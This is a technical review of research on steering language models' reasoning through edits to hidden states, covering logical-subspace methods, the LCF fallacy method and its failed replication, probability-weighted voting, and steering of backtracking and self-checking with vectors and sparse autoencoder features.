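Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025), in *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, compared a model's hidden states on problems it had solved with its states on either problems it had got wrong or strings of 75 random characters. They took the axis along which the differences varied most and added it at the middle layer as a steering vector, which they call a control vector. Steering improved Mistral 7B's performance on simple deductions (mice are afraid of wolves, Gertrude is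 a mouse, so what is Gertrude afraid of?) and on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. In one problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white. The unsteered model added 2 and 1/2 and answered 2.5. The steered model first worked out that half of 2 is 1, and answered 3.

A vector from the deduction problems raised the maths score almost as much as one from the maths problems, so it may capture something general, though not necessarily reasoning. Because the contrast was random characters, much of the vector must represent the difference between meaningful text and gibberish. The gain on GSM8K also came from subtracting the vector. The minus sign proves little by itself, since which way along an axis counts as positive is arbitrary, but it means that Højer and colleagues had to find the helpful direction by trying many strengths.

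### What two versions of a proof share

Fang and colleagues look for a logical direction by writing each proof twice. Here is one of their examples, about invented creatures:

| In words | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Mip is a flurp. | flurp(Mip) |
| All flurps are red. | ∀x (flurp(x) → red(x)) |
| So Mip is red. | red(Mip) |
| All red things are warm. | ∀x (red(x) → warm(x)) |
| So Mip is warm. | warm(Mip) |

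The two versions look different but contain the same inferences, so whatever the model's hidden states for them have in common might be the reasoning itself.

To find it, the researchers had the model read both versions of each proof and averaged its hidden states over the tokens, which gave one list of numbers per version. For PrOntoQA, they did this with 1,000 pairs of proofs. They then compressed the lists, keeping 98% of the variation, and applied canonical correlation analysis, a statistical method that finds what two sets of measurements share.

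The method gives every proof two scores. One is a weighted sum of the numbers for the version in words (x), and the other is a weighted sum of the numbers for the version in symbols (y). It then searches for the weights a and b that make the two scores rise and fall together as closely as possible from one proof to the next:

maximise corr(a·x, b·y)

Suppose that over five proofs the first number in x runs 1, 4, 2, 5, 3 and the second number in y runs 2, 8, 4, 10, 6, while the other numbers show no such pattern. The method would put all the weight in a on the first number and all the weight in b on the second, because those two are perfectly correlated. It then finds another pair of weightings, uncorrelated with the first pair, and repeats this step, which Fang and colleagues do until they have 32 pairs.

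The 32 weightings for the version in words give 32 directions in the hidden states. Together these directions span what the researchers call the logical subspace. Any hidden state h has a part that lies within this subspace, much as an object has a shadow on the floor. That part is the projection of h, written Ph. During generation, the program lengthens it:

h ← h + λ‖h‖ · Ph/‖Ph‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h and λ is the steering strength. For example, let h be (3, 4), which has length 5, and let the subspace be the first axis. The projection is (3, 0). With λ = 0.1, the program adds 0.5 in that direction, so the new state is (3.5, 4).

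If h had been (−3, 4), the same formula would have given (−3.5, 4). A fixed steering vector would push both states in the same direction, but this method amplifies whatever the model already represents in the subspace, sound or unsound. It can only help if the model already leans toward sound reasoning but the signal is too weak.

The two versions of a proof share words such as "Mip", "flurp" and "red" as well as their logic, so a method that looks for common patterns will also pick up the subject matter. When Fang and colleagues measured which words lay most within the subspace, names and concepts ranked above negations and quantifiers such as "every". For FOLIO, which has no written proofs, they paired the premises and hypothesis in words with the same statements in symbols. They ended both versions with the same sentence giving the correct answer, so the two versions had the answer in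 common too. The model did not see this sentence at test time. A useful control would be pairs of texts that use the same words but draw conclusions that don't follow.

### Gains over greedy decoding

The researchers steered one layer, and only while the model wrote its reasoning chain. For each model and test, they chose the layer and strength on separate questions, so they did not pick the best strength after seeing the results. Each cell below gives the accuracy of greedy decoding, steering, and greedy decoding with three worked examples in the prompt, in that order.

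| Model | FOLIO | PrOntoQA | ProofWriter, closed world | ProofWriter, open world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7 / 61.1 / 60.6 | 70.6 / 75.4 / 72.4 | 51.4 / 55.6 / 66.4 | 50.7 / 55.3 / 63.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.2 / 53.7 / 42.4 | 50.0 / 53.4 / 61.4 | 46.6 / 49.8 / 56.8 | 37.1 / 38.7 / 51.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 42.9 / 45.8 / 51.2 | 48.6 / 55.0 / 51.2 | 54.6 / 56.6 / 58.0 | 39.1 / 42.9 / 42.9 |
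| Gemma 2 9B | 58.1 / 65.5 / 68.0 | 87.4 / 90.2 / 82.8 | 71.4 / 73.8 / 72.8 | 75.0 / 76.6 / 71.9 |
| Phi-3-mini | 62.6 / 66.0 / 68.0 | 59.6 / 70.6 / 63.8 | 59.6 / 63.4 / 69.2 | 51.1 / 56.1 / 73.9 |

Steering beat plain greedy decoding in all 20 comparisons, by 1.6 to 11.0 points. Many of the individual gains are small enough to be noise, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce gains in all 20. Steering also barely slowed Llama 3.1 8B, which generated 176 tokens per second with it and 179 without.

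Prompting with three worked examples did better than steering in 11 comparisons and worse in 8, with one tie. It averaged 62.4%, against 60.3% for steering and 56.0% for plain greedy decoding. On closed-world ProofWriter, Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.4% with the examples but only 55.6% with steering, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Examples are easy to add to a prompt, so steering has to be judged against them. The two methods may fix some of the same mistakes, since Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.6% on PrOntoQA with both, slightly less than with steering alone.

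Fang and colleagues also tried random directions on PrOntoQA, which gave no consistent gain and often lowered accuracy. A negative strength, which shrinks the part of the state in the subspace, lowered accuracy sharply. So the choice of subspace matters, and so does its size. Accuracy was 73.0% with 16 directions instead of 32, and 71.0% with 64, barely above the 70.6% without steering. The researchers consider this robust, but most of the gain disappeared when they doubled the subspace, though they did not retune the strength.

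The subspace from PrOntoQA transferred to other tests of logic. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 3.0 and 4.4 points on two forms of LogiQA 2.0, and by 3.2 points on ReClor, a reading test that requires logical reasoning. Phi-3-mini gained 2.6 and 3.6 points on the two forms of LogiQA. With 500 questions for each form of LogiQA, any one of those gains could be due to chance, but all of them are positive. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, accuracy went from 65.2% to 65.0%. The method also helped the one reasoning model tested, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3, which improved on PrOntoQA at all six steering strengths, from 87.2% to as much as 93.2%.

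### Loops and the token cap

Each model had 1,024 tokens to finish its answer, and an unfinished answer counted as wrong. Accuracy depended only on the final answer, so a model could gain points just by finishing more often. A guess on PrOntoQA is right half the time. If steering led another 10% of the chains to finish, and each ended in a guess, accuracy would rise by 5 points, about the same as the 4.8 points Llama 3.1 8B gained.

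There is good evidence that steering ends loops. In one problem, the unsteered model found the key fact about a creature called Polly, then repeated many times that it could not conclude anything, and finally gave the wrong answer. The steered model combined the fact with the rule about Polly's category and stopped. On average across the 500 test questions, steering shortened chains that had been wrong by 9.83 steps and lengthened chains that had been right by 2.11 steps.

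Some of that contrast would appear with any change to the model, because loops occur mostly in the wrong chains and almost any disturbance might break one. But random directions did not help, so amplifying this subspace seems to do something more specific than disturb the model. It might strengthen the inferences, or just keep the model's attention on the names and categories in the question.

Fang and colleagues interpret the change in wording as a sign that the chains became more deductive. "Know" became a third less common and "so" became 18% more common, though "because" became 18% less common. Word counts can't show whether the steps are valid, but a program could check this directly on PrOntoQA. It would also help to know how many unsteered chains reached the length cap and whether the gain remains when the cap is raised.

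### Separating content from logic

The logical subspace probably mixes logic with subject matter. In *Content-free Logical Modification of Large Language Model*, Wu, Bu and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this by training a network to separate the two. Their method, the Logic Control Framework (LCF), has three small trained parts. One maps a hidden state h to a content vector c, another maps h to a logic vector l, and a decoder combines c and l back into a hidden state.

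Training has several aims. The decoder must rebuild the original state from its two parts. The logic vectors of valid conclusions must be similar to one another and unlike those of invalid conclusions. If x and y are the logic vectors of two valid conclusions and each nⱼ is the logic vector of an invalid one, training minimises

L = −log [ e^(s(x,y)/τ) / (e^(s(x,y)/τ) + Σⱼ e^(s(nⱼ,y)/τ)) ]

where s measures similarity and τ sets how sharply differences count. Suppose x and y have a similarity of 0.9, there is one invalid conclusion with a similarity of 0.8 to y, and τ is 0.1. The loss is 0.31. If training lowers the second similarity to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.02. A matching term does the same for invalid conclusions.

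Another term is meant to keep logic out of the content vector. The researchers take a valid and an invalid conclusion about the same subject and swap their logic vectors. The valid conclusion's content vector, combined with the invalid conclusion's logic vector, should decode to the invalid conclusion's state.

When the model is in use, LCF moves the logic vector from the invalid region toward the valid region, leaves the content vector alone, and decodes the result into a target state h*. It then moves the actual state a distance η toward that target:

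l⁺ = l + (mean of valid − mean of invalid)

h* = decoder(c, l⁺)

h ← h + η(h* − h)/‖h* − h‖

Wu and colleagues tested this on LFUD, which covers 12 types of fallacy in 67 everyday scenarios, and kept 17 of the scenarios for testing. In one task, the model has to pick the valid conclusion over two invalid ones and "I have no comment". Llama 2 7B's score rose from 51.5% to 75.0%, and five other models gained 16 to 27 points.

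In the other task, the model writes its own conclusion. LCF raised the share of Llama 2's conclusions rated valid from 58.8% to 96.6% when the judge was one the researchers had trained on the same types of fallacy. With GPT-4 as the judge, the share rose less, from 70.6% to 83.8%. LCF beat ordinary fine-tuning by 18 points according to the trained judge and by 4 according to GPT-4.

Their examples suggest that the edited model often learned to hedge. From the premise that many people think the garden needs watering, Llama 2 concluded that it does. With LCF, it wrote that the garden "may need watering, but it is not a certainty", which is better. But from the premise that nobody has ever seen Brenda not practising the violin, the edited model concluded that she is likely to be a skilled violinist. This doesn't follow, since Brenda may practise constantly and still play badly. A judge that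 associates fallacies with absolute statements would still favour the hedged conclusion.

### The replication

Cho and Kweon found no public code for LCF, so they rebuilt it from the paper's description and tested it on the 204 LFUD questions. The margin below is the probability the model gives the valid option minus the probability it gives the invalid ones, in percentage points. The p-values are for the change in that margin.

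| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, with LCF | Margin, original | Margin, with LCF | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.9% | 31.4% | 6.11 | 7.83 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32.4% | 27.0% | 10.50 | 2.44 | under 0.001 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.3% | 27.5% | 14.20 | 3.23 | 0.002 |
| Vicuna 7B | 40.7% | 40.2% | 19.23 | 18.35 | 0.20 |

No model improved significantly, and the margin fell significantly for two. Qwen answered three more questions correctly, while Llama 2 answered 11 fewer and Mistral 16 fewer. Vicuna ran in a separate implementation, so its margins are not comparable with the others. When the researchers retrained the Qwen version from five random starting points, its margin rose above the original every time. The small rise is therefore repeatable, but it comes from a few questions. On 50 questions from FOLIO, Qwen's margin instead fell from 13.58 to 9.40, though that change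 wasn't significant either.

Two sets of Korean legal arguments gave opposite results for the same model. Accuracy fell from 72.5% to 62.5% on one and rose from 60.0% to 67.5% on the other. Each set had only 40 test questions, so the drop was four answers and the rise was three.

Cho and Kweon then checked whether the model represents validity. A probe at the best point in the network separated valid from invalid conclusions with 82% accuracy. When they pooled the states from all the layers that LCF edits, accuracy fell to 52%, which is about chance. For comparison, a similar probe on a different collection of texts detected signs of suicide risk with 95% accuracy. Validity seems to be encoded more weakly than subject matter, and only in some parts of the network, so an edit across many layers would mostly change something else.

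They next steered only at the best point. Adding the probe's direction at increasing strengths lowered Qwen's margin from 3.96 to 2.40, and a random direction of the same length lowered it to 2.13. Llama 2's margin fell from 4.85 to 1.85 with the probe's direction and to 1.80 with the random one. (These margins were scored differently from those in the table.) The direction that best reveals validity was no better for steering than a random one. The trained LCF edit had almost no effect when applied only at that point.

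K-CAST, the nearest-neighbour gate of Valentino and colleagues, did no better on fallacies. It turned steering on for 98% of the tokens, so it rarely held steering back, and Qwen's margin fell from 3.96 to 0.74. Cho and Kweon attribute this to a mismatch between the gate's stored examples, which were short conclusions, and the test texts, which were full questions.

The one success came on syllogisms like those in the earlier experiments. Removing the direction for believability from Qwen's hidden states raised accuracy from 97.5% to 100%, which is one more correct answer out of 40. Llama 2 answered "no" to every syllogism with or without the change.

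### How far the replication can be trusted

The replication shows that the published description of LCF is not enough to reproduce its gains, but it is weaker evidence that the method cannot work. Both teams had a language model write the valid conclusions they needed for training, but only Wu and colleagues reviewed and corrected theirs by hand. When Cho and Kweon later had a second model check a sample of their conclusions, it accepted only 28% as strictly valid. An edit that moves states toward a "valid" region built from such examples could easily fail or do harm.

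The noisy labels also make the probe's 82% accuracy harder to interpret. A language model wrote the valid conclusions, while the invalid ones came from the dataset, so the probe may have learned to tell two writing styles apart. If it did, the failure to steer with its direction is little evidence about a true direction for validity.

The two studies report different scores even without steering. Unedited Llama 2 scored 51.5% in the original experiment and 32.4% in the replication, and Mistral scored 57.8% and 35.3%. Small differences in the prompt or in how a program extracts the chosen option can cause gaps like these. But a gap of about 20 points is almost as large as the disputed gain from steering, and the replicators could not find its cause without the original code.

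The 96.6% figure depends on a judge that the original team did not release. Cho and Kweon trained a substitute, but it was useless for one model because it labelled every conclusion valid. GPT-4's ratings showed an improvement in the original experiment but none in theirs.

They did not test Fang and colleagues' logical subspace method, which has better controls than LCF but still needs independent replication.

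### Voting instead of editing

Cho and Kweon tested a second method, RPC, which leaves the hidden states alone. It comes from Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*. RPC is a form of self-consistency that weights each chain's vote by the probability that the model assigned to the chain, so the score of an answer y is

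score(y) = Σ p(t), summed over the distinct sampled chains t that end in y

Suppose three chains with probabilities 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02 give the answer 12, and two with probabilities 0.05 and 0.04 give 15. Self-consistency picks 12 because more chains end in it. RPC picks 15 because it adds up the probabilities of the chains behind each answer, which gives 0.09 for 15 and 0.04 for 12. Before the vote, RPC discards chains with unusually low probability, which it identifies by fitting two overlapping distributions to the probabilities, one for likely chains and one for unlikely chains.

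Zhou and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for the weighting. If an answer has true probability p and self-consistency uses n chains, the variance of its estimate is p(1 − p)/n, which falls slowly as n grows. With RPC, the error shrinks exponentially, in proportion to αⁿ, where α = 1 − p/k and k is the number of different chains that lead to the answer. But this decline is slow when k is large, and a long solution can be worded in an astronomical number of ways. Even if k is only a million and p is 0.6, αⁿ is still above 0.9999 after 128 chains. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect faster progress on long chains, and the support for RPC comes from the experiments.

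In those experiments, a 7-billion-parameter maths model averaged 26.11% accuracy on four tests with RPC and 24.82% with self-consistency. Most of the difference came from one test, MathOdyssey, where it rose from 28.25% to 31.62%. RPC also matched self-consistency's best result with at most half as many chains.

Cho and Kweon got 26.15% when they ran the released program on the released chains, which confirms the calculation but isn't a new experiment. They then sampled new chains from Qwen3-8B for seven other tests, including database queries, legal citations and grade-school maths. RPC was never significantly better or worse than self-consistency. On the database queries, RPC led by 2.5 points with 32 chains per question, a difference of two questions out of 80. When they enlarged the test to 200 questions, it trailed by 0.25 points.

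Most of these tests used 8 chains per question, compared with 64 or 128 in the original, so RPC may have had too few chains to work well. Still, Cho and Kweon consider voting the safer choice because it never did significant harm. This is expected, since RPC can only pick an answer the model has already produced and usually agrees with the majority, while an edit to the hidden states can lead the model to answers it would never have given otherwise.

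### Why a readable property may not be controllable

A probe can detect a mistake in a model's hidden states even when reversing the signal it reads would not correct the mistake. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. Earlier layers leave a trace of the model's judgement in the second number, but later layers use only the first to choose the next word. A probe that reads the second number will be accurate, but changing that number will reverse the probe's prediction without changing the model's output.

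Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied such a failure on medical exam questions. Liu had Llama 3.1 8B answer each training question ten times. If at least six of the chains were right, Liu labelled the wrong ones "overthinking", since the model could evidently reach the answer. These mistakes seem ideal for steering to fix.

A probe distinguished overthinking from other wrong chains with 71.6% accuracy, only slightly better than the 66.7% from always guessing "other". A second probe, which separated overthinking from correct chains, reached 81.5%. Liu then tried 29 combinations of direction, layer and strength on 1,273 new questions, and none reliably raised accuracy. The direction from this second comparison raised accuracy by 1.5 points, which is within the range of chance, and lowered it by 3.8 points when applied more strongly.

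The steering was strong enough to change between 38% and 56% of the answers in the three conditions that Liu examined closely. In the harmful conditions, it spoiled two to three or more correct answers for each wrong one it fixed. The code itself worked, since it could also make the model refuse more requests of doubtful safety, from 4 out of 50 before steering to 9 at best.

Part of the explanation is that the overthinking direction is hardly specific to overthinking. About 88% of it coincides with a general difference between correct and incorrect chains, which the model may need to solve the problem. When Liu removed the overthinking direction from the hidden states, 131 wrong answers became right but 177 right answers became wrong, and accuracy fell by 3.6 points. Removing random directions had almost no effect. So the model uses this direction, or something closely tied to it, and steering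 along it disrupts good reasoning as well as bad. The direction for refusing requests overlapped very little with these others, which may be why it was easier to steer.

Individual chains also differ too much for one correction to work for all of them. The spread within each group was two to four times the distance between the group averages. Even when Liu moved the overthinking states by the difference between the averages, only 58% ended up closer to the correct group.

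Timing probably matters as well, because a signal that appears as the model goes wrong may come too late to prevent the error. The probe read the hidden state at the last token, after the model had completed the chain and written the wrong answer. A similar probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, was right only 54.4% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

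These results cover fixed directions in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A small trained network that calculated a different correction for each state did better, gaining 2.8 points. It was still imprecise, correcting 140 wrong answers but making 104 correct ones wrong.

The probe was more useful for deciding which answers to trust. Withholding the 40% of answers that a correctness probe rated lowest left a set with accuracy 5.5 points higher than the full set. Using the probe to choose among ten sampled chains raised accuracy by 5.3 points to 70.7%, slightly below the 72.7% from a majority vote.

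## Steering how a model reasons: backtracking, checking and choice of strategy

A model's reasoning habits are easier to steer than the validity of its reasoning. A sentence that begins "Wait, let me check" is easy to recognise, so researchers can collect thousands of examples without judging whether any step follows from the one before. They can then make a model check its work, backtrack or change its method more or less often, but many of these experiments make it hard to tell whether the answers improve.

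### Six habits and four steering vectors

Venhoff and colleagues sorted the sentences of reasoning chains into six kinds: restating the problem, deducing, adding outside knowledge, testing an example, expressing uncertainty, and backtracking, which means abandoning one approach for another. Restating and deducing made up similar shares of the sentences from reasoning models and ordinary models. The reasoning models expressed uncertainty and backtracked more, tested somewhat more examples, and added less outside knowledge.

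The researchers made steering vectors only for the last four kinds. They left out deduction, the kind closest to logic, because every language model does it, which leaves no contrast between models to use.

Each vector also drew on the token just before a labelled sentence, where the model turns to the habit. To find the layer where a vector u had the most effect, they could have rerun the model for every layer and sentence. That would have been slow, so they used a linear approximation called attribution patching:

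ΔL ≈ u · ∂L/∂h

Here L measures the change in the next-token probabilities and h is the hidden state. If the gradient ∂L/∂h is (0.2, −0.1) and u is (3, −1), the estimated change is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. The researchers chose layer 12 of 32 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. They avoided some early layers that also scored highly, because the vectors from those layers mostly represented particular words.

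On 50 new tasks, each of the other three vectors generally controlled the habit it targeted, as the backtracking vector did. Venhoff and colleagues measured how often each habit appeared but not accuracy. A model that backtracks twice as often might be repairing more errors or abandoning more good approaches.

### A direction from before reasoning training

DeepSeek built one of these reasoning models from Llama 3.1 8B. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the origin of this model's backtracking direction. They had the reasoning model write 300 chains, ran both it and the original Llama on those chains, and computed a backtracking vector from each model's hidden states. The best vectors came from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking started, usually near the beginning of the previous sentence.

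The original Llama's vector made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" about as often as the reasoning model's own vector did. Neither vector had this effect on the original Llama. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, so they probably capture much the same thing. The original Llama apparently represented something that reasoning training later connected to backtracking.

It is unclear what the direction represents. It does more than raise the probability of "wait" or "but". It is also present at many points where no backtracking follows and absent at some where it does, so Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several triggers. The direction controls backtracking without reliably predicting it, the reverse of the result for validity in the work on fallacies.

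The evidence comes from one pair of models and counts only how often two words appear. Random noise also made the reasoning model write "wait" more often, though much less than the backtracking vector did. Some of the extra backtracking may therefore be a response to any disturbance.

### SEAL and its unstable examples

Several methods reduce backtracking and checking because reasoning models often do too much of both. SEAL, which Chen and colleagues published in 2025, splits chains into paragraphs and uses keywords such as "wait", "verify" and "alternatively" to identify those that reflect on earlier work or change direction. It treats the rest as execution, meaning ordinary progress through the solution. For each problem, it computes

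d = (mean state of reflective paragraphs) − (mean state of execution paragraphs)

using the hidden state at the first token of each paragraph. It averages d over the problems and scales the result to length one. During generation, it subtracts a multiple of this vector at paragraph breaks, which makes reflection rarer.

In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the keywords identify points where the model is really inclined to reflect. At each of 541 points that the keywords picked out across 100 problems, they cut the chain just before the paragraph and generated ten new continuations. The reflection reappeared in at least eight of the ten at only 36 points (6.7%), and in none of them at 54% of points.

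The low rates show that the hidden states before most of these paragraphs did not make reflection likely. The researchers' conclusion that most keyword matches are coincidental goes too far, because a model may genuinely reflect at a point where it does so only one time in five. The low rates are still a problem for SEAL, which averages all the points together.

Their stability filter keeps only the 36 reliable points out of 541. This raises the average chance of reflection from 0.167 to about 0.9, which by their estimate makes the signal 5.4 times stronger. But averaging over fewer points also increases the noise, by a factor of about √(541/36), or 3.9, if the noise at each point is independent. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore improves by a factor of only about 1.4. The researchers also removed four directions that mostly represented the subject of the question, which helped slightly.

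They tested the vectors on MATH-500 with DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, using greedy decoding. The last row combines the filter with removing the subject directions.

| Method | Accuracy, cap of 1,024 tokens | Accuracy, cap of 4,096 tokens | Average words, cap of 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 18.2% | 60.8% | 1,547 |
| Prompt asking for less reflection | not reported | 67.2% | 1,116 |
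| SEAL | 42.6% | 73.4% | 1,103 |
| SEAL with stability filter | 50.4% | 78.4% | 1,008 |

Five vectors, each built from 36 randomly chosen points, averaged 42.5% at the shorter cap, about the same as SEAL, so the filter's advantage comes from which points it keeps. However, Zhuang and colleagues chose the threshold of eight out of ten by comparing scores on MATH-500 itself, so the advantage may be somewhat inflated.

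### Better reasoning or finished answers

The token cap makes these gains hard to interpret, as it did for the logical subspace. The unsteered model solved more than three times as many problems with 4,096 tokens as with 1,024, which means many of its failures at the shorter cap were unfinished answers. Shortening the chains would have fixed some of these failures without improving the reasoning.

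If that explains the gains, they should shrink as the token cap rises, and they do. SEAL added 24.4 points at 1,024 tokens and 12.6 at 4,096. With the filter, the gain fell from 32.2 to 17.6 points.

When DeepSeek released the same model in January 2025, it reported a score of 83.9% on MATH-500 with a limit of 32,768 tokens, higher than the best steered score of 78.4%. The comparison isn't exact, because DeepSeek sampled its answers at random and averaged the scores, while the steered score came from greedy decoding, which makes these models more likely to get stuck in loops. Steering probably recovered about three-quarters of the accuracy lost to the short cap and the loops. These results provide no evidence that it enabled the model to solve problems it otherwise couldn't.

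Length may not be the whole explanation. The prompt and SEAL produced answers of nearly the same average length, yet SEAL scored 6.2 points higher. Similar averages can hide a difference in how many answers hit the cap, so it would be useful to compare the share of answers that finished under each method and the accuracy of those answers.

*VERS* removed most of the cap's effect by testing SEAL on Qwen3-1.7B with a token limit high enough for most of the model's ordinary answers to finish. These average 5,602 tokens on MATH-500. On 400 other problems from the same collection, SEAL reduced the number of tokens by 18.6%, but it lowered accuracy by 1.75 points instead of raising it.

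The same doubt applies to other methods reported to both shorten chains and raise accuracy. In *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) suppress checking and backtracking through selected attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier tokens. Their largest gain in accuracy, 17.5%, and their largest saving in tokens, 37.6%, came from the same model on the same test, as one would expect if unfinished answers accounted for some of the model's errors before steering.

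### Choosing a strategy with sparse autoencoder features

Reflection covers several activities, and a model that needs to reread the question gains little from checking its arithmetic again. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SAE-Steering, which aims to select among five strategies: understanding the problem, planning, backtracking, verifying by another method, and trying a hypothesis. It uses sparse autoencoder features, which should mix different habits less than an average over examples does.

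The autoencoder has 65,536 features, too many to test individually, so the method selects them in two stages. The first stage multiplies each feature's direction by the model's output matrix to estimate how much the feature would raise the score of every token. It keeps a feature if at least two of the ten tokens it raises most are keywords for the strategy, such as "another" and "approach" for verification, and the feature raises those keywords' scores by more than a set amount. This left 143 features for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 357 for Qwen3-8B.

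The second stage tests each remaining feature on 50 partial solutions. The model continues each solution twice for 512 tokens, once with the feature added at every token and once without it. GPT-4o judges whether the strategy appears more often in the steered version, and the method picks the feature that succeeds most often.

In the final test, three language models judged by majority vote whether each method had produced more of the requested strategy. SAE-Steering succeeded in 76% of cases on competition mathematics and 87% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Ordinary steering vectors succeeded in 62% and 72%, and instructions inserted into the chain in 43% and 51%. Directly raising the probability of the keywords did worst, with 41% and 49%. In one example, under the keyword method, the model wrote "let me check m=another value" but kept testing numbers as before, whereas the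 SAE feature led it to look for another approach.

Fang, Wang and colleagues infer that the features encode strategies rather than just words, but they steered the last layer. If they changed that layer's output, as their description implies, no later layer could process the change, and its only direct effect would be to raise the probabilities of some tokens and lower those of others. A feature shifts probabilities across the whole vocabulary, while the keyword method raises those of only a few words, which could explain why the feature works better. The model can still change strategy, because it continues from whatever words it has written.

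### What the seven-point gain means

The researchers also used the features to repair wrong answers. They sampled eight solutions per problem, kept only the wrong ones, added "wait" to the end of each chain, and steered the reasoning that followed. A small trained network, the router, chose among the three best features for each strategy. The table gives the share of wrong answers that became right.

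| Model and test | "Wait" without steering | Ordinary steering vector | SAE-Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 8B, MATH-500 | 21% | 22% | 33% |
| DeepSeek 8B, AIME 2025 | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| DeepSeek 8B, GPQA | 6% | 9% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 18% | 21% | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 7% | 8% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 5% | 8% | 12% |

SAE-Steering corrects more of the answers already known to be wrong than extra thinking without steering does, by an average of 7 percentage points. The paper calls this a 7% improvement in accuracy, but it is an improvement in the correction rate. The comparison is better than those for SEAL, because SAE-Steering and unsteered extra thinking both extend the chain and the limit was 32,768 tokens.

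The effect on ordinary accuracy would be much smaller. On MATH-500, only 495 of the DeepSeek model's 4,000 sampled answers were wrong, so correcting another 12% of those would raise overall accuracy by about 1.5 points. For Qwen3-8B, which had only 141 wrong answers, the gain would be about 0.2 points. On the much harder AIME 2025, the gain would be roughly 2 to 3 points for either model.

Even these figures apply only if there is a way to identify the wrong answers and steer only those. The experiment included only wrong answers, so it didn't measure how many right answers the same steering would make wrong. On a multiple-choice test such as GPQA, a method could also correct more answers just by making the model change its answer more often.

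The features can also be used to suppress a behavior. Subtracting the verification feature throughout the DeepSeek model's chains on AIME 2024 made verification 30% rarer and shortened the chains by 14%. Accuracy fell from 46.7% to 43.3%, which would be one problem out of 30.

### Editing a description of a hidden state

*VERS* builds a steering vector from a change in wording instead of from contrasting examples. It uses a natural language autoencoder, in which one system describes hidden states in words and another turns the descriptions back into hidden states. Each description ends with a prediction of what text comes next, and *VERS* edits that prediction.

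The method takes one correct solution to a competition problem and finds 35 paragraph breaks followed by an expression of doubt. At one of them, the model has calculated an area as 624 although the problem gives it as 288, and the description predicts that the model will wonder about a miscalculation. *VERS* replaces this prediction with one in which the derivation simply continues. It does the same at the other breaks:

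δ = (state rebuilt from the edited description) − (state rebuilt from the original description)

It scales each δ to length one, averages them, and scales the average to length one again to get a direction N. During generation, it changes the state at each paragraph break after the first 256 tokens:

h ← h + α‖h‖N

With α = 1, the setting for Qwen3-1.7B, the added vector has the same norm as the hidden state. The descriptions are not needed at this stage, so steering is as simple as with any fixed vector.

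On the full GSM8K test, this reduced the number of tokens by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 points, from 90.3%. A prompt asking for a concise solution saved 34.9% of the tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy. On MATH-500, *VERS* saved 31.3% of the tokens and lost 3.05 points of accuracy. Random vectors of the same magnitude made answers longer on that test, so the savings depend on the direction. With a fitted linear map, the same direction also saved 30–35% of the tokens in three larger Qwen3 models, the largest with 235 billion parameters.

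The contribution of the descriptions is less clear. The autoencoder captures only 30% of the variation in hidden states from reasoning chains, compared with 63% for web pages and chat. The description in the example above also contained a quotation that wasn't in the chain. Vitenko, who developed the method, did not test whether converting generic texts about checking and continuing into hidden states would give an equally good direction. An ordinary difference of averages reduced length by 20.1% on MATH-500 with a smaller loss of accuracy, so *VERS* mainly offers a different balance between length and accuracy.

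### The checks that matter

*VERS* reduces accuracy more on harder problems. On MATH-500, the loss grew from zero at the easiest level to 8.2 points at the hardest. On 128 competition problems, accuracy fell by 7.0 points for the smallest model and by 3.2 to 5.6 points for the larger ones. These losses suggest that some of the suppressed checks were useful, although strong steering has other side effects. For example, the smallest model switched to Chinese in 37% of its answers to the competition problems.

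*VERS* measured how often checks help by asking the model for an answer before and after each episode of doubt in 1,000 chains. The answer was right both times in 41% of episodes and wrong both times in most of the others. Only 1.8% of episodes turned a wrong answer into a right one. The figures imply that a little over 1% did the reverse, so checks helped only slightly more often than they did harm.

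Rare repairs still add up over a long chain. In another experiment, Vitenko stopped the model once it had given the same answer at four paragraph breaks in a row. Compared with letting the model continue, returning that answer lowered accuracy by 13.7 points, and having the model stop thinking and write out an answer lowered it by 3.9 points. Reasoning after an answer seems settled is therefore sometimes useful, even though Scalena and colleagues lost little accuracy by stopping at the commitment boundary.

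Ideally, steering would remove only the redundant checks. The hidden states contain some information about which ones those are. A probe applied to these states at each paragraph break scored a break before a useful check higher than another break 84% of the time. *VERS* used this probe to turn off steering when a useful check seemed likely. This saved 20.1% of the tokens and preserved no more accuracy than turning steering off equally often at random, which saved 29.5%.

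Building a direction from redundant checks alone didn't help either. The resulting direction was almost identical to one built from useful checks, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98. A fixed vector can therefore make the model check less, but it can't remove only the checks of correct results and keep those of errors such as the area of 624.

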